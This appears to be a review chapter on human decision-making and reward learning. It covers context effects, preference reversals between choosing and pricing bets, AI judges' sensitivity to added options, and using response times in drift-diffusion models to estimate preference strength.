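Some training methods fail even when people compare only two messages at a time. Inclusive learning, which is meant to reflect the variety of preferences in a population, treats the probability that the language model gives a message as that message's reward. If 60% of people prefer the popular message in each pair, training pushes the model to make every popular message 1.5 times as probable as every other message. With 10 possible messages of each kind, the popular messages together get 60% of the probability, as intended. With 10 popular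 messages and 100 others, they get only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for a method called sequence likelihood calibration. They expect both methods to favor long answers, because there are many more ways to word a long answer than a short one.

All these failures come from near-duplicates, as in the similarity effect. Attraction would do the opposite. If a list contained one good answer and two slightly worse versions of it, the worse versions would make people choose the good answer more often. Answers sampled from one language model often differ in this way, so the two effects could partly cancel out. Since attraction is weak with realistic options, vote splitting is probably the larger risk, and developers can avoid it without a model of deliberation by collecting pairwise comparisons or full rankings.

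### Learning context effects from data

A program can also learn context effects without a theory of where they come from. It keeps the noisy-rational formula but lets the utility of each option depend on the rest of the set:

utility of j = v(j) + Σ v(j; k) + Σ v(j; k, l) + …

Here v(j) is the option's base utility, v(j; k) is the change in that utility when option k is present, and v(j; k, l) is the further change when k and l are both present. The sums run over the other options in the set. The term v(A; k) is positive when k is a decoy that helps A and negative when k is a near-duplicate that takes choices from A. In a compromise effect, v(A; k, l) is positive when k and l are the extremes on either side of A.

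The context-dependent model that Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander published in 2019 includes only the first sum. It still needs 380 separate terms of the form v(j; k) for 20 options, and it cannot make predictions about options missing from its training data. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a neural network to compute these terms from the options' features. Each layer adds interactions of one higher order, so users can limit the complexity of the context effects by choosing the number of layers. With one layer and no features, DeepHalo can reproduce the 2019 model.

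For shopping trips in the San Francisco area, the logit model assigned an average probability of 17.8% (again a geometric mean) to the means of transport people chose. A model with only the first sum assigned 20.8%, and DeepHalo assigned 21.7%. Including interactions among more than three options barely raised this probability. For hotel bookings from Expedia, with up to 38 hotels in a set, the average was 7.2% for logit and 8.0% for DeepHalo.

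These gains overstate the importance of context, because DeepHalo is more flexible than the logit model in other ways too. Zhang and colleagues also tested neural models that ignore context. The best of these achieved about four fifths of DeepHalo's improvement over logit on a large London travel survey, and about half on the hotel data. Also, no one assigned the options at random. People without a car may have different options and different tastes, so a model can mistake differences between people for effects of the option set.

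Flexible models need far more data than process models. The London survey contains about 81,000 trips and the Expedia data about 276,000 bookings, whereas Berkowitsch and colleagues fitted decision field theory to a single student's choices. But a flexible model can learn attraction in one setting and repulsion in another, while a process model with a fixed mechanism may be able to produce only one.

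What a flexible model cannot do is say which part of the utility a reward learner should keep. The obvious candidate is the base utility v(j), but choices do not identify it. In a choice between A and B, the log-odds equal

[v(A) + v(A; B)] − [v(B) + v(B; A)]

If people choose A 73% of the time, this difference is 1, and any division of it between base utility and context fits the data equally well. Adding D to the set shows how much D changes the odds, but not whether the odds with or without D are closer to what people value. Decision field theory attributes D's influence to inhibition, which implies that the program should discard it. This conclusion is only as strong as the evidence for inhibition. A developer who uses a flexible model has to decide explicitly which odds better reflect what people value, for instance by treating choices from pairs as the standard.

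### AI judges

Developers also use AI systems to choose among options in place of people. A reward model that scores each answer separately cannot show context effects, but a system that reads the whole list before it responds can. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested for these effects in Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They preregistered their hypotheses and made about 300,000 calls. The tasks were to classify news stories and customers' requests, so every text had a correct label.

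For each text, the researchers measured the log-odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label. Every kind of added label changed the log-odds. In the two main datasets, the typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 from repeating the call alone. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, had an effect. Longer lists had larger effects, and at 255 options the log-odds had typically shifted by about 1.

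The shifts were in the same direction as the similarity effect. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer and moved the odds toward the correct one by about 0.10. When the added label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the probability of the correct answer fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas under IIA it would have fallen to 49%. Jev therefore largely avoided the red bus/blue bus mistake, although it gave the paraphrase only about half as much probability as the original wording.

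Rajput and colleagues found no sign of attraction, but they did not test the standard attraction effect, because their added labels were similar to an existing one without being worse versions of it. They also did not test for compromise effects or have Jev judge the quality of AI outputs, where there may be no correct answer. Xu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 as a simulated annotator is closer to that use, but it reveals little about the judge's own tendencies because the researchers built the split in tastes into the data. They told GPT-4 to look for a concise answer in 30% of cases and an informative one in the rest.

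The researchers also compared Jev with a small language model that read all the options in its prompt. Adding one option typically moved that model's odds by 0.7 to 1.1, much more than it moved Jev's. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label almost eliminated the influence of the other options, but the label with the highest score was then correct 8.7 percentage points less often. Comparing the options seems to have helped Jev find the right answer, so a developer who removes context effects this way may get more consistent scores but worse judgments.

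## Laboratory experiments on preference reversals

A preference reversal occurs when people's preference between the same options changes with the question they are asked, unlike a context effect, which depends on a change in the set of options. Reward learning is vulnerable to preference reversals whenever developers combine different kinds of judgment, such as when some annotators compare two answers and others score single answers.

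### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In the classic experiment, reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired a safer bet with a long shot of almost the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. Later they saw each bet on its own and named a price for it. Anyone who uses the same values for choosing and pricing should put the higher price on the bet they chose.

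In the first experiment, 173 students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In the second, 66 students named the highest price they would pay. Only 14 students took part in the third, but they played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel and gave every answer three times. The published proportions give these reversal rates:

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet: priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot: priced the safer bet higher |
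|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers could produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether they could produce all of them. Their model assumed that people truly prefer the safer bet with the same probability p in both tasks, and that each task has its own error rate. They could then solve for p(1 − p) from how often each combination of answers occurred. This product cannot exceed 0.25, but the three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270.

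People also used different information when choosing between bets than when pricing them. The second experiment had 49 pairs of bets with varied payoffs. People chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safer bet did. The size of the losses didn't affect which bet they priced higher. The ratio of the two prizes correlated with which bet they priced higher (0.55) but not with which one they chose (−0.03). A program that modeled reward as a weighted sum of features would therefore infer from the choices that people care about losses and from the prices that they care about prizes.

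Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward, usually too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. The safer bet needs little adjustment. In the first experiment, prices for safer bets averaged 7 cents below expected value, and prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above it.

The researchers found the pattern again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, as they reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972). Two economists, Grether and Plott, set out to discredit the finding in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They designed experiments to eliminate causes they suspected, such as weak incentives and confusion about the task. The reversals remained, and in their data paying participants made them more common.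 *Preference Reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2016) reports that in most experiments since, 40 to 80% of choices of the safer bet lead to a reversal, compared with 5 to 30% of choices of the long shot. Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether (1996) did make reversals less common, in an experiment where participants named prices in repeated auctions and could learn from the results. Annotators who score answers can rarely learn from results in this way.

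### Overpricing or circular preferences

A reversal could mean that a person's preferences go in a circle. They might prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safer bet. No reward function can represent such preferences, so a better model of deliberation would not help a program designed to find one. Alternatively, the person's preferences may be consistent, but the prices they give for the bets may not reflect those preferences accurately.

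In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) separated these explanations by adding choices between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter then offers $5 in place of each bet. If the person keeps the long shot but gives up the safer bet, both prices match these choices, and the three choices are circular. If they take the $5 instead of the long shot, they have overpriced the long shot. About two thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone, and only about a tenth from circular choices.

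Tversky and colleagues also found reversals with delayed payments. For example, participants would choose $2,500 in 5 years over $3,550 in 10 years but set a higher price on the later payment. More than half appeared to switch in this way. *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (2022) reports similar rates even after allowing for imprecise answers, but disputes their explanation for most of the reversals. The finding that pricing causes reversals is therefore less certain for delayed payments than for gambles.

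Those payments were imaginary. Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues (2021), in *Preference reversals between intertemporal choice and pricing*, used smaller sums and paid out some of them. Their 38 participants considered 88 pairs, such as $15 in 40 days or $20 in 70 days. They chose the larger, later payment about 32% of the time but priced it higher about 54% of the time. The researchers then fitted a standard formula in which a payment of x after a delay t is worth x/(1 + kt). Their estimate of the discount rate k was more than 1,000 times as high from choices as from prices, though the estimate from prices was very uncertain, so the true ratio could be far smaller. Still, a program would classify these people as impulsive if it learned from their choices but as patient if it learned from their prices.

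### One option at a time

When people price options instead of choosing between them, they have to give a number, and they usually see one option at a time. Hsee showed in 1996 that seeing options one at a time can reverse preferences by itself. Participants imagined buying a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered about $27 for the 20,000-entry dictionary and $19 for the 10,000-entry one. People who saw only one offered about $20 if it was the 20,000-entry dictionary and $24 if it was the 10,000-entry one.

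Every participant named a price, so the use of prices cannot explain the difference. Hsee proposes that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. In an accumulation model, an attribute that a person cannot judge alone would contribute little evidence until they had another option to compare it with.

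The same could happen when an annotator scores a single proof. They might mark it down for its ugly layout but fail to notice that it skips a case, which a second proof would have made obvious. This is a reason to prefer comparisons to scores. But comparing can also draw attention to differences that matter little in use. Someone who buys a dictionary normally uses only that one, and a chatbot's users normally read one answer, so a difference that shows up only when two answers are side by side may not affect how well either serves the reader.

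### Pricing as a search

Johnson and Busemeyer's 2005 process model produces preference reversals while keeping subjective values the same across tasks. Only the way people respond differs, as Kvam and colleagues put it. In the model, a person choosing between two bets accumulates evidence for one over the other, as in decision field theory. To price a bet, the person repeats this process, comparing the bet with one candidate price after another.

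If the evidence favors the bet, the person tries a higher price, and if it favors the cash, a lower one. When the evidence is balanced, they may judge the two equal and stop, giving the current price as their answer. Balance is most likely when the price is close to what the bet is worth to them. But random fluctuations can also balance the evidence at a price that is much too high or too low, so the answer depends on where the search began. Johnson and Busemeyer assume that sellers start near the top of the bet's range of payoffs and buyers near the bottom.

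To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose someone values a near-certain $6 at $5 and a small chance of $16 at $4, so they choose the safer bet. To set a selling price for the long shot, they start at $16 and come down in steps of $4. Ignoring any steps back up, suppose the chance of stopping at each price they reach is 10% at $16, 20% at $12, 30% at $8 and 100% at $4. The four prices then have probabilities of about 10%, 18%, 22% and 50%, and the average is about $7.50, although the bet is worth only $4 to them. The price of the safer bet can't exceed $6, its largest payoff, so the person prices the long shot higher about half the time, without any change in what they value.

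A buyer who starts at $0, with the same 30% chance of stopping one step away from the bet's worth, would offer an average of $2.80 for the long shot. This fits the lower reversal rate that Lichtenstein and Slovic found with buying prices.

A reward learner using this model would keep the values of $5 and $4 and discard the starting points and stopping probabilities. It could not estimate all of these from prices alone, because a high price can come from a high value or from stopping early. Choices provide the missing information only if the learner assumes that they come from the same values and that the choice process introduces no bias.

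### Response times and gaze

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to test a simpler account. In their model, choices always follow a person's true values. The prices people give equal those values plus random error, and long shots are overpriced on average. If two bets are worth almost the same to someone, a small pricing error can reverse their order, and the person also takes longer to choose between them. Choices that are part of a reversal should therefore be slower than other choices.

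In the first experiment, 141 students priced bets, chose between them in 20 pairs, and then priced them again. In three of four analyses that controlled for features of the bets and participants, choices of the safer bet took 8 to 12% longer when they led to reversals. The fourth analysis showed no clear difference.

This result fits poorly with Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, in which participants rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average rating among those who chose the safer bet was 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not. A four-point scale may have been too coarse to detect a modest difference. Both results could also be right, because a strong tendency to overprice long shots would reverse some clear preferences along with the weak ones.

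In a second experiment with 215 students, some participants ranked sets of six bets instead of pricing them. Among them, reversals of the usual kind were much rarer, and the opposite kind was more frequent. Choices that led to reversals were still slower. This supports the model, in which random error produces reversals and overpricing determines which kind is more common.

But the model predicted that the two kinds of reversal would be equally frequent with rankings. One possible reason they weren't is that choices contain errors too. Participants chose the safer bet about two thirds of the time. Suppose they truly preferred it in 70% of pairs and made random errors 10% of the time in each task. Then reversals would follow 14% of choices of the safer bet and 26% of choices of the long shot, because errors make up a larger share of the rarer choice. The experiment doesn't show that this happened,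 but the possibility is a reason not to equate choices with true values.

Ranking the bets earlier, rather than pricing them, also made students choose between them faster. The median choice took 9.6 seconds among students who ranked the bets with no mention of prices and 13.4 seconds among those who priced them, although the choice task was identical. If mean decision times fell in the same proportion, an estimator that divides mean choice by mean decision time would produce preference estimates about 40% stronger for the students who ranked the bets.

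In *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021) used eye tracking to examine the proposed cause more directly. They showed each bet's prize and probability in separate boxes, and had 30 students price the bets and 29 rank them. The students who priced the bets looked more at the prizes, relative to the probabilities, than those who ranked them. Looking more at a long shot was also modestly associated with overpricing it, but looking more at a safer bet was not.

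Earlier studies found similar effects. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2012 that people looked more at amounts than at probabilities when they named a price, and more at probabilities when they chose. In Schkade and Johnson's *Cognitive Processes in Preference Reversals* (1989), people who made choices took much less time and often compared the bets directly instead of considering them one by one. These experiments show that the question changes what people look at. Because they varied the question but didn't control where people looked, they can't determine how much of the overpricing comes from looking at the prize and how much comes from other causes, such as starting the search there.

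### Which answer expresses the person's values

Even if a model explains both a person's choices and his prices, a reward learner still needs to know which to use. For example, one student in the 1971 experiments considered two bets. The long shot gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost him 150. The safer bet gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost him 100. He chose the safer bet all three times, but he priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When an interviewer asked whether he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices, he said yes, according to a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic.

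He would lose money if he acted on both answers. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet, and then buy the safer bet back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and own nothing, and the trader could repeat the cycle. An AI agent that traded for him using his stated prices and choices could incur the same losses.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 participants who had reversed their preferences and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing about the sequence of trades. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. Most participants seem to have regarded the inconsistency as a reason to reconsider, but the interviewer was pressing them to. Lichtenstein and Slovic also do not report whether the participants changed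 their choices or their prices.

One response is that the student has a consistent inner preference, which a program can recover by removing error. To see what that takes, suppose he would give up the long shot for any sum above 350 points in a direct choice, and the safer bet for any sum above 400. His choices then put the long shot 50 points below the safer bet, and his final prices put it 150 points above. Let d be the true difference, b the bias in his choices and k the bias in his prices:

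d + b = −50

d + k = 150

If choices are unbiased, d is −50 and he overprices the long shot by 200 points. If prices are unbiased, d is 150 and he undervalues the long shot by 200 points when choosing. Any value of d in between also fits, because there are two equations and three unknowns.

Tversky and colleagues' test does not remove this ambiguity. It counts a bet as overpriced if a person sets its price above the amount of cash they would choose over it, so it treats choices as the standard. Someone who treats prices as the standard could interpret the same data as people undervaluing the bet when they choose. This reading is plausible, since Tversky and colleagues also proposed in 1988 that choice can be biased toward whichever attribute seems most important.

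The better argument for trusting the choices is based on how people set prices. One participant, whose long shot won on 7 numbers of the roulette wheel and lost on 29, admitted that he hadn't been thinking of those odds when he named his price. Ignoring the odds is a mistake on almost any view of what he wanted. A program designed around this argument would set d at −50 and pick the safer bet. The argument would be weaker if similar evidence showed that people neglect the size of the prize when they choose.

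In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a more cautious rule, which counts one option as better than another only if people never choose the other when both are available, whatever the context. Prices can count as choices here because, in one of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' payment schemes, the computer drew two bets at random and participants played the one they had priced higher. The student would get the long shot if his prices determined which bet he played, but he gets the safer bet when he chooses directly, so the rule does not rank the two.

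The rule would still give a program some guidance. In both contexts the student prefers the long shot to 300 points and prefers 600 points to the long shot, so the program could refuse an offer of 300 points for his ticket and accept one of 600. Between 350 and 550 points it would have no guidance. Testing more contexts can only widen this range, and if any odd context can overturn a ranking, the rule may end up ranking very little. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow researchers to exclude choices that people made while misperceiving their options. The choice made by the man who forgot the odds is a natural candidate. Process data can help identify such choices, since they can show which information a person took in without requiring assumptions about what the person really wants.

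Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences when someone asks for them. One participant said that his assessment of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something." Another said he used two different models for bidding and choosing and wouldn't change them. On this view, a price and a choice can both be genuine but measure different quantities. A reward learner would have to store each answer with its question. It would pick the safer bet when the student wanted one to play, and refuse less than 550 points when he wanted to sell the long shot. It would also have to avoid acting on the two answers in sequence, or it would repeat the trades that lost him 150 points.

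People's earlier answers help predict their answers to new questions, which would be impossible if they constructed every preference from nothing. In Kvam and colleagues' experiment, the pairs in which more people chose the later payment tended to be those in which more people priced it higher, with a correlation of 0.38. The researchers take this as a sign that choices and prices may share a representation of value. Slovic's view is most plausible for close trade-offs like the one between these two bets, which the experimenters designed to be difficult.

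Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the idea that each person has an inner rational agent, whose consistent preferences are distorted before they show in behavior. They accept that people make mistakes, such as misreading a probability, but see no psychological reason to think that someone who made none would always weigh a likely small win against an unlikely large one in the same way. If they are right, the fixed values in Johnson and Busemeyer's model would be a convenient assumption that helps to fit the data, and a good fit would not show that the student had been trying to act on those values.

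Sugden proposes giving people opportunities instead of acting on preferences inferred for them, so the program should offer the student both bets and let him take one. This is easy with a bet but harder in RLHF, where developers must train a reward model in advance and cannot consult every user about every answer. Giving the two bets the same reward score would not represent the absence of a ranking, because equal scores would imply that a small bonus on either bet would make the student prefer that bet. Under the figures above, he would still choose the safer bet if the long shot gained another 10 points, and he would still price the long shot higher if the safer bet gained another 10.

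## Tests of response times as a measure of preference strength

To weigh one benefit against another, a reward learner must estimate how strongly people prefer an option, as well as which one they prefer. In the drift-diffusion model, stronger preferences lead to faster decisions, so response times provide information about strength that choices leave out. A reward learner can use this link only if preference strength has a large enough effect on real response times relative to other factors.

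### Laboratory evidence

Experimenters have found since the 1930s that people take longer to decide when the alternatives are nearly equal. They found this first in perceptual tasks with a right answer and later in choices that depend on taste. Outside the laboratory, Card and colleagues found in 2024 that journal editors take longer over a paper when its quality makes the decision close.

*Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) tested in several experiments whether response times reveal much about one person's preferences, since an average pattern might be too weak to do so. Even when all participants had chosen the same option, the researchers could rank them by response time and predict their choices in other problems. For example, suppose two people both take $10 today over $12 next month, one at once and the other after hesitating. The second person is probably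 closer to accepting the delay, so is more likely to wait if the later payment rises to $14. Response times also helped predict whether people would repeat their choice when they faced the same problem again.

Some researchers have inferred preferences from response times without using the choices. If someone is slowest when choosing between $10 today and $13 next month, the two are probably worth about the same to them, which gives an estimate of how much they discount delayed payments. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* found that discount rates estimated this way were nearly identical to those estimated from choices. Konovalov and Krajbich had more mixed results with a method based on the peak in response times. Its estimates correlated with choice-based ones at 0.88 for a parameter of risky choice and 0.44 for discounting, but only 0.12 for one of two parameters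 of social preferences. A few unusually slow responses could distort its estimates, and an alternative based on the slowest tenth of responses was more reliable.

These methods also rely on knowing that people want more money and want it sooner. Response times alone do not reveal which of two options a person prefers.

Predicting choices in a new setting is a harder test of a model than fitting choices already observed. Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, compared the usual logistic model, fitted to choices, with a drift-diffusion model fitted to choices and response times. Each model used data from one kind of choice to predict behavior in another, related kind, and the drift-diffusion model predicted better. Since both models use the same formula for choices, the improvement presumably came from the response times.

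### Revealing a preference without a noise model

The Bradley–Terry model and the simplest drift-diffusion model both assume a particular form of noise, and a wrong assumption can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose that, to one person, option A seems better than option B by 1 on 60% of occasions and worse by 2 on the other 40%. They choose A 60% of the time, although B seems better by 0.2 on average. A program that assumes symmetric noise, as the Bradley–Terry model does, would infer that they prefer A.

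Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that response times can rule out such mistakes. They assume only that a person chooses whichever option seems better at the time, and chooses faster when it seems better by more. Let p(A) be the share of choices that go to A, and F(t | A) the fraction of those choices that the person makes within time t. The choices reveal that the person prefers A on average if, for every t,

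p(A)·F(t | A) ≥ p(B)·F(t | B)

In other words, whatever time limit one picks, the person chose A within it at least as often as B.

The proof uses the fact that choices made within a given time limit are the ones where the momentary difference was above some size. If the condition holds for every limit, then for every size d, A seemed better by d or more at least as often as B did. So the average difference cannot favor B. In the example, choices of B are faster because B's advantage is larger when it occurs. With a short enough limit, only choices of B remain, so the condition fails and the program draws no conclusion. If A seemed better by 2 on 60% of occasions and B by 1 on the rest, the condition would hold and the program would correctly infer a preference for A.

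The condition can hold even if choices of B are somewhat faster than choices of A, for example when someone chooses A 90% of the time. Data from the drift-diffusion model with a constant boundary satisfy the condition whenever A is chosen more than half the time, because decision times have the same distribution for both choices.

If the noise is symmetric, majority choices reveal which option is better, and response times can also rank options that a person has never compared. Suppose someone chooses A over C 80% of the time, and by 2 seconds they have chosen A in half of all trials. That time corresponds to the median difference between A and C, which equals the average difference when noise is symmetric. If it takes 3 seconds before they have chosen B over C in half of all trials, A must beat C by more than B does, so they prefer A to B. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice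 Predictions Using Response Times*, applied a method of this kind to two datasets of choices between risky prospects, and it predicted new choices better than standard methods that assume a formula for utility.

All these results require many choices between the same options, which RLHF datasets rarely contain. They also concern how good the options seem to the person at the time, so a habit of quickly picking the longer answer would still count as a preference.

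### Testing the drift-diffusion model

Most estimators for reward learning assume the full drift-diffusion model. In *Testing the drift-diffusion model*, Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020) worked out what data could disprove the model. Their test allows a boundary of any shape, so it does not reject the model merely because people become less cautious as they deliberate.

For a single pair of options, let p(t) be the share of people's choices at time t that go to the more popular option. Fudenberg and colleagues define the imbalance of choices at that time as

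I(t) = (2p(t) − 1)·ln[p(t) / (1 − p(t))]

The imbalance is 0 when choices are evenly split and grows as they become more one-sided. The revealed drift is the square root of the average imbalance divided by twice the mean decision time. The revealed boundary at time t is the log-odds of the choices at that time divided by twice the revealed drift. For example, if the better option gets 88% of choices at every decision time, the log-odds are 2 and the imbalance is about 1.52. With a mean decision time of 0.76, the revealed drift is 1 and the revealed boundary is constant at 1.

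A drift and a boundary together determine the predicted distribution of decision times. The data fit the model if and only if this distribution matches the observed one. A drift-diffusion model with a constant boundary can reproduce any pair of mean choice and mean decision time, so these means alone cannot test the model. An estimator that divides mean choice by mean decision time therefore cannot detect when people decide in some other way.

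Fudenberg and colleagues add two conditions for data from several pairs. The revealed boundary must be the same for every pair, and the revealed drifts must add up. If the drift is 1 for A over B and 0.5 for B over C, it must be 1.5 for A over C. A reward learner needs this second condition because no set of rewards can reproduce drifts that don't add up. Decision field theory predicts that the condition will fail when some options are easier to compare than others. A researcher could therefore use the test to check whether drift measures a difference in reward.

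Response times include reading time, which makes the test harder to apply. Fudenberg and colleagues can allow for a fixed non-decision time, but they conjecture that if this time varies at random, one cannot recover its distribution without restricting the shape of the boundary.

### Other causes of slow responses

White and Kitchen (2022) discuss what they call the reverse-inference problem, in which researchers infer a mental process from a response time that several processes could have produced. An annotator may be slow because the answers are about equally good, but also because the answers are long, or because the annotator is tired or careful. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) likewise describe response times as an often noisy and confounded proxy for preference strength.

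Including reading time in response times can cause very large errors in estimates of preference strength. Suppose an annotator always picks the better answer and takes 5 seconds to decide after reading both. Reading takes 10 seconds for a short pair of answers and 60 seconds for a long pair. Dividing mean choice by total response time gives 1/15 for the short pair and 1/65 for the long pair, so the preference between the short answers appears more than four times as strong.

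The condition of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoids this problem. It compares choices of A with choices of B within one pair, so adding 60 seconds to every response leaves it unchanged. Their method for ranking options that a person has never compared does have this problem, because it compares times across pairs.

Fatigue can distort estimates in either direction. An annotator who becomes less careful over a session might lower their boundary from 1.5 to 1. With a drift of 1, the ratio of drift to boundary then rises from 0.67 to 1, so their preferences appear 50% stronger. If fatigue instead makes them take in less of each answer, the drift falls and their preferences appear weaker. Complexity also reduces the drift when it makes the better option harder to identify, even if just as much is at stake.

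Models of choice and response time can separate some of these causes. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* describes a blind test in which 17 teams analyzed the same 14 datasets. Each dataset compared two conditions of a simple choice task, and the teams had to work out what the experimenters had changed, such as the difficulty of the task or how cautious people were. The teams reached broadly similar conclusions, though some conclusions depended on the method, and simple methods often did as well as complex ones. But these tasks provided many short decisions under controlled conditions, whereas an annotator who judges a few dozen pairs of essays produces much less data and spends much more of the response time reading.

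### Estimating rewards from choices and times

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* uses the ratio of mean choice to mean decision time to learn rewards. It assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a product's price and quality. For each pair of options, the ratio then equals the weighted difference in features divided by the boundary. The method calculates this ratio for every pair it has asked about and fits the weights by ordinary linear regression. The boundary is unknown, but it does not affect the ranking of options.

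In one example from this research, an online shop asks whether a customer wants to buy or skip each recommended product. Customers skip almost everything, so their choices barely distinguish a product they find dull from one they hate, but a quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one.

Their mathematical results show how quickly choices become less informative. In the table below, the boundary is 1, and higher numbers mean each comparison provides more information about the reward difference.

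| Drift | Information from choices alone | Information from choices and times (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The second column is the variance of the choice, which falls exponentially as the preference grows stronger and mistakes become rare. The third is the mean decision time, which falls much more slowly. At a drift of 3, a program that ignores decision times would need more than 30 times as many comparisons as one that uses them to estimate the difference equally well, but decision times add little when the options are nearly equal.

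In simulations where the person's time was fixed, a program that used only choices did worse when it concentrated on pairs that seemed close than when it ignored how close they seemed. Choices between close options are the most informative, but the program can't identify close pairs in advance, and people take longest to answer them.

Those simulations drew on three datasets of human choices and response times, and adding response times reduced the number of wrong recommendations in all three. However, the researchers used each participant's data only to fit a drift-diffusion model, then generated new choices and times from that model. The simulated people therefore decided exactly as the estimator assumes. The results indicate how much response times could help if the model were right, but they are not evidence that it is right. The finding that leaving non-decision time in the data did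 little harm is similarly limited, because each simulated person's non-decision time was constant. The researchers warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourced work, where people's focus varies.

The regression method absorbs the boundary into the scale of the weights. In *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues instead estimate drift and boundary separately, partly by combining the ratio with the log-odds of the choices. In the simulations, an estimator that used this combination performed less consistently than the plain ratio. Log-odds are unstable when people almost always choose the same way, because one more mistake can change them greatly.

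#### Pairs that people judge only once

The regression needs an average decision time for each pair, but preference datasets usually contain one judgment per pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, address this by training a second model to predict the average time for any pair from its features. The simplest approach would then choose the reward difference r that minimizes the average of

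(Y − r·t)²

Here Y is the choice, coded as +1 or −1, and t is the predicted time. An error in the predicted time directly changes the inferred reward. If the true difference is 2 and the predicted time is 20% too high, the program infers 1.67.

Sawarni and colleagues instead start from a rough estimate of the reward difference, r₀, which can come from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. If T is the time the person actually took, they minimize the average of

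(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

The extra term corrects for the gap between the actual and predicted times. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the error in the final reward is

(r₀ − true r) × (1 − true mean time / t)

so it is the product of the error in the rough estimate and the relative error in the predicted time. With the same 20% error in time and a rough estimate of 1.8, the program now infers 1.97. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal, because small errors in the auxiliary estimates have almost no effect on the result.

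The researchers prove that, when rewards are a weighted sum of features, the error of a choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows only polynomially. They also improve on the existing guarantee for the regression method, which depends on the quickest pair in the dataset, so that one very easy comparison weakens it for every other pair. Such a comparison affects only an average in the new guarantee.

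Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the response times in their experiments. The most realistic experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images made from written prompts. They took the "true" rewards from PickScore, an existing reward model, and generated both choices and response times from the drift-diffusion model. The orthogonal loss recovered PickScore's rewards with much lower error than a loss that used only choices or the simpler loss that used response times. It has not yet been tested on response times from real people, which include reading time and lapses, and the main analysis also assumes that the boundary and the non-decision time are known.

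#### A test with real response times

Echenique and colleagues proposed another loss in 2025 that works with single judgments and needs no second model. For each judgment, with choice z and time t, the program predicts the ratio g of mean choice to mean time and pays a penalty of

t·g²/2 − z·g

The average of this penalty over many judgments of one pair is smallest when g equals the mean choice divided by the mean time. The program can add up penalties across pairs, so it can learn the reward function even if no pair appears twice.

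They tested it on data from Amasino and colleagues (2019), in which 100 people each made about 141 choices between a smaller sum today and $10 later. They trained each model on each person's first 100 choices and predicted the rest. The model that used response times was wrong on 6.3% of predictions, compared with 7.5% for the same model trained on choices alone, or about one fewer mistake in every 80 predictions. A race model that also used response times was wrong on 12.2%, so adding response times did not make up for a poorly fitting account of the decision.

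Using response times also changed the estimates, making almost 90% of participants appear more patient than they did from choices alone. Echenique and colleagues consider these estimates more credible because the model that produced them predicts better. But they had no independent measure of patience, and the estimates might have shifted because something other than preference strength affected the response times.

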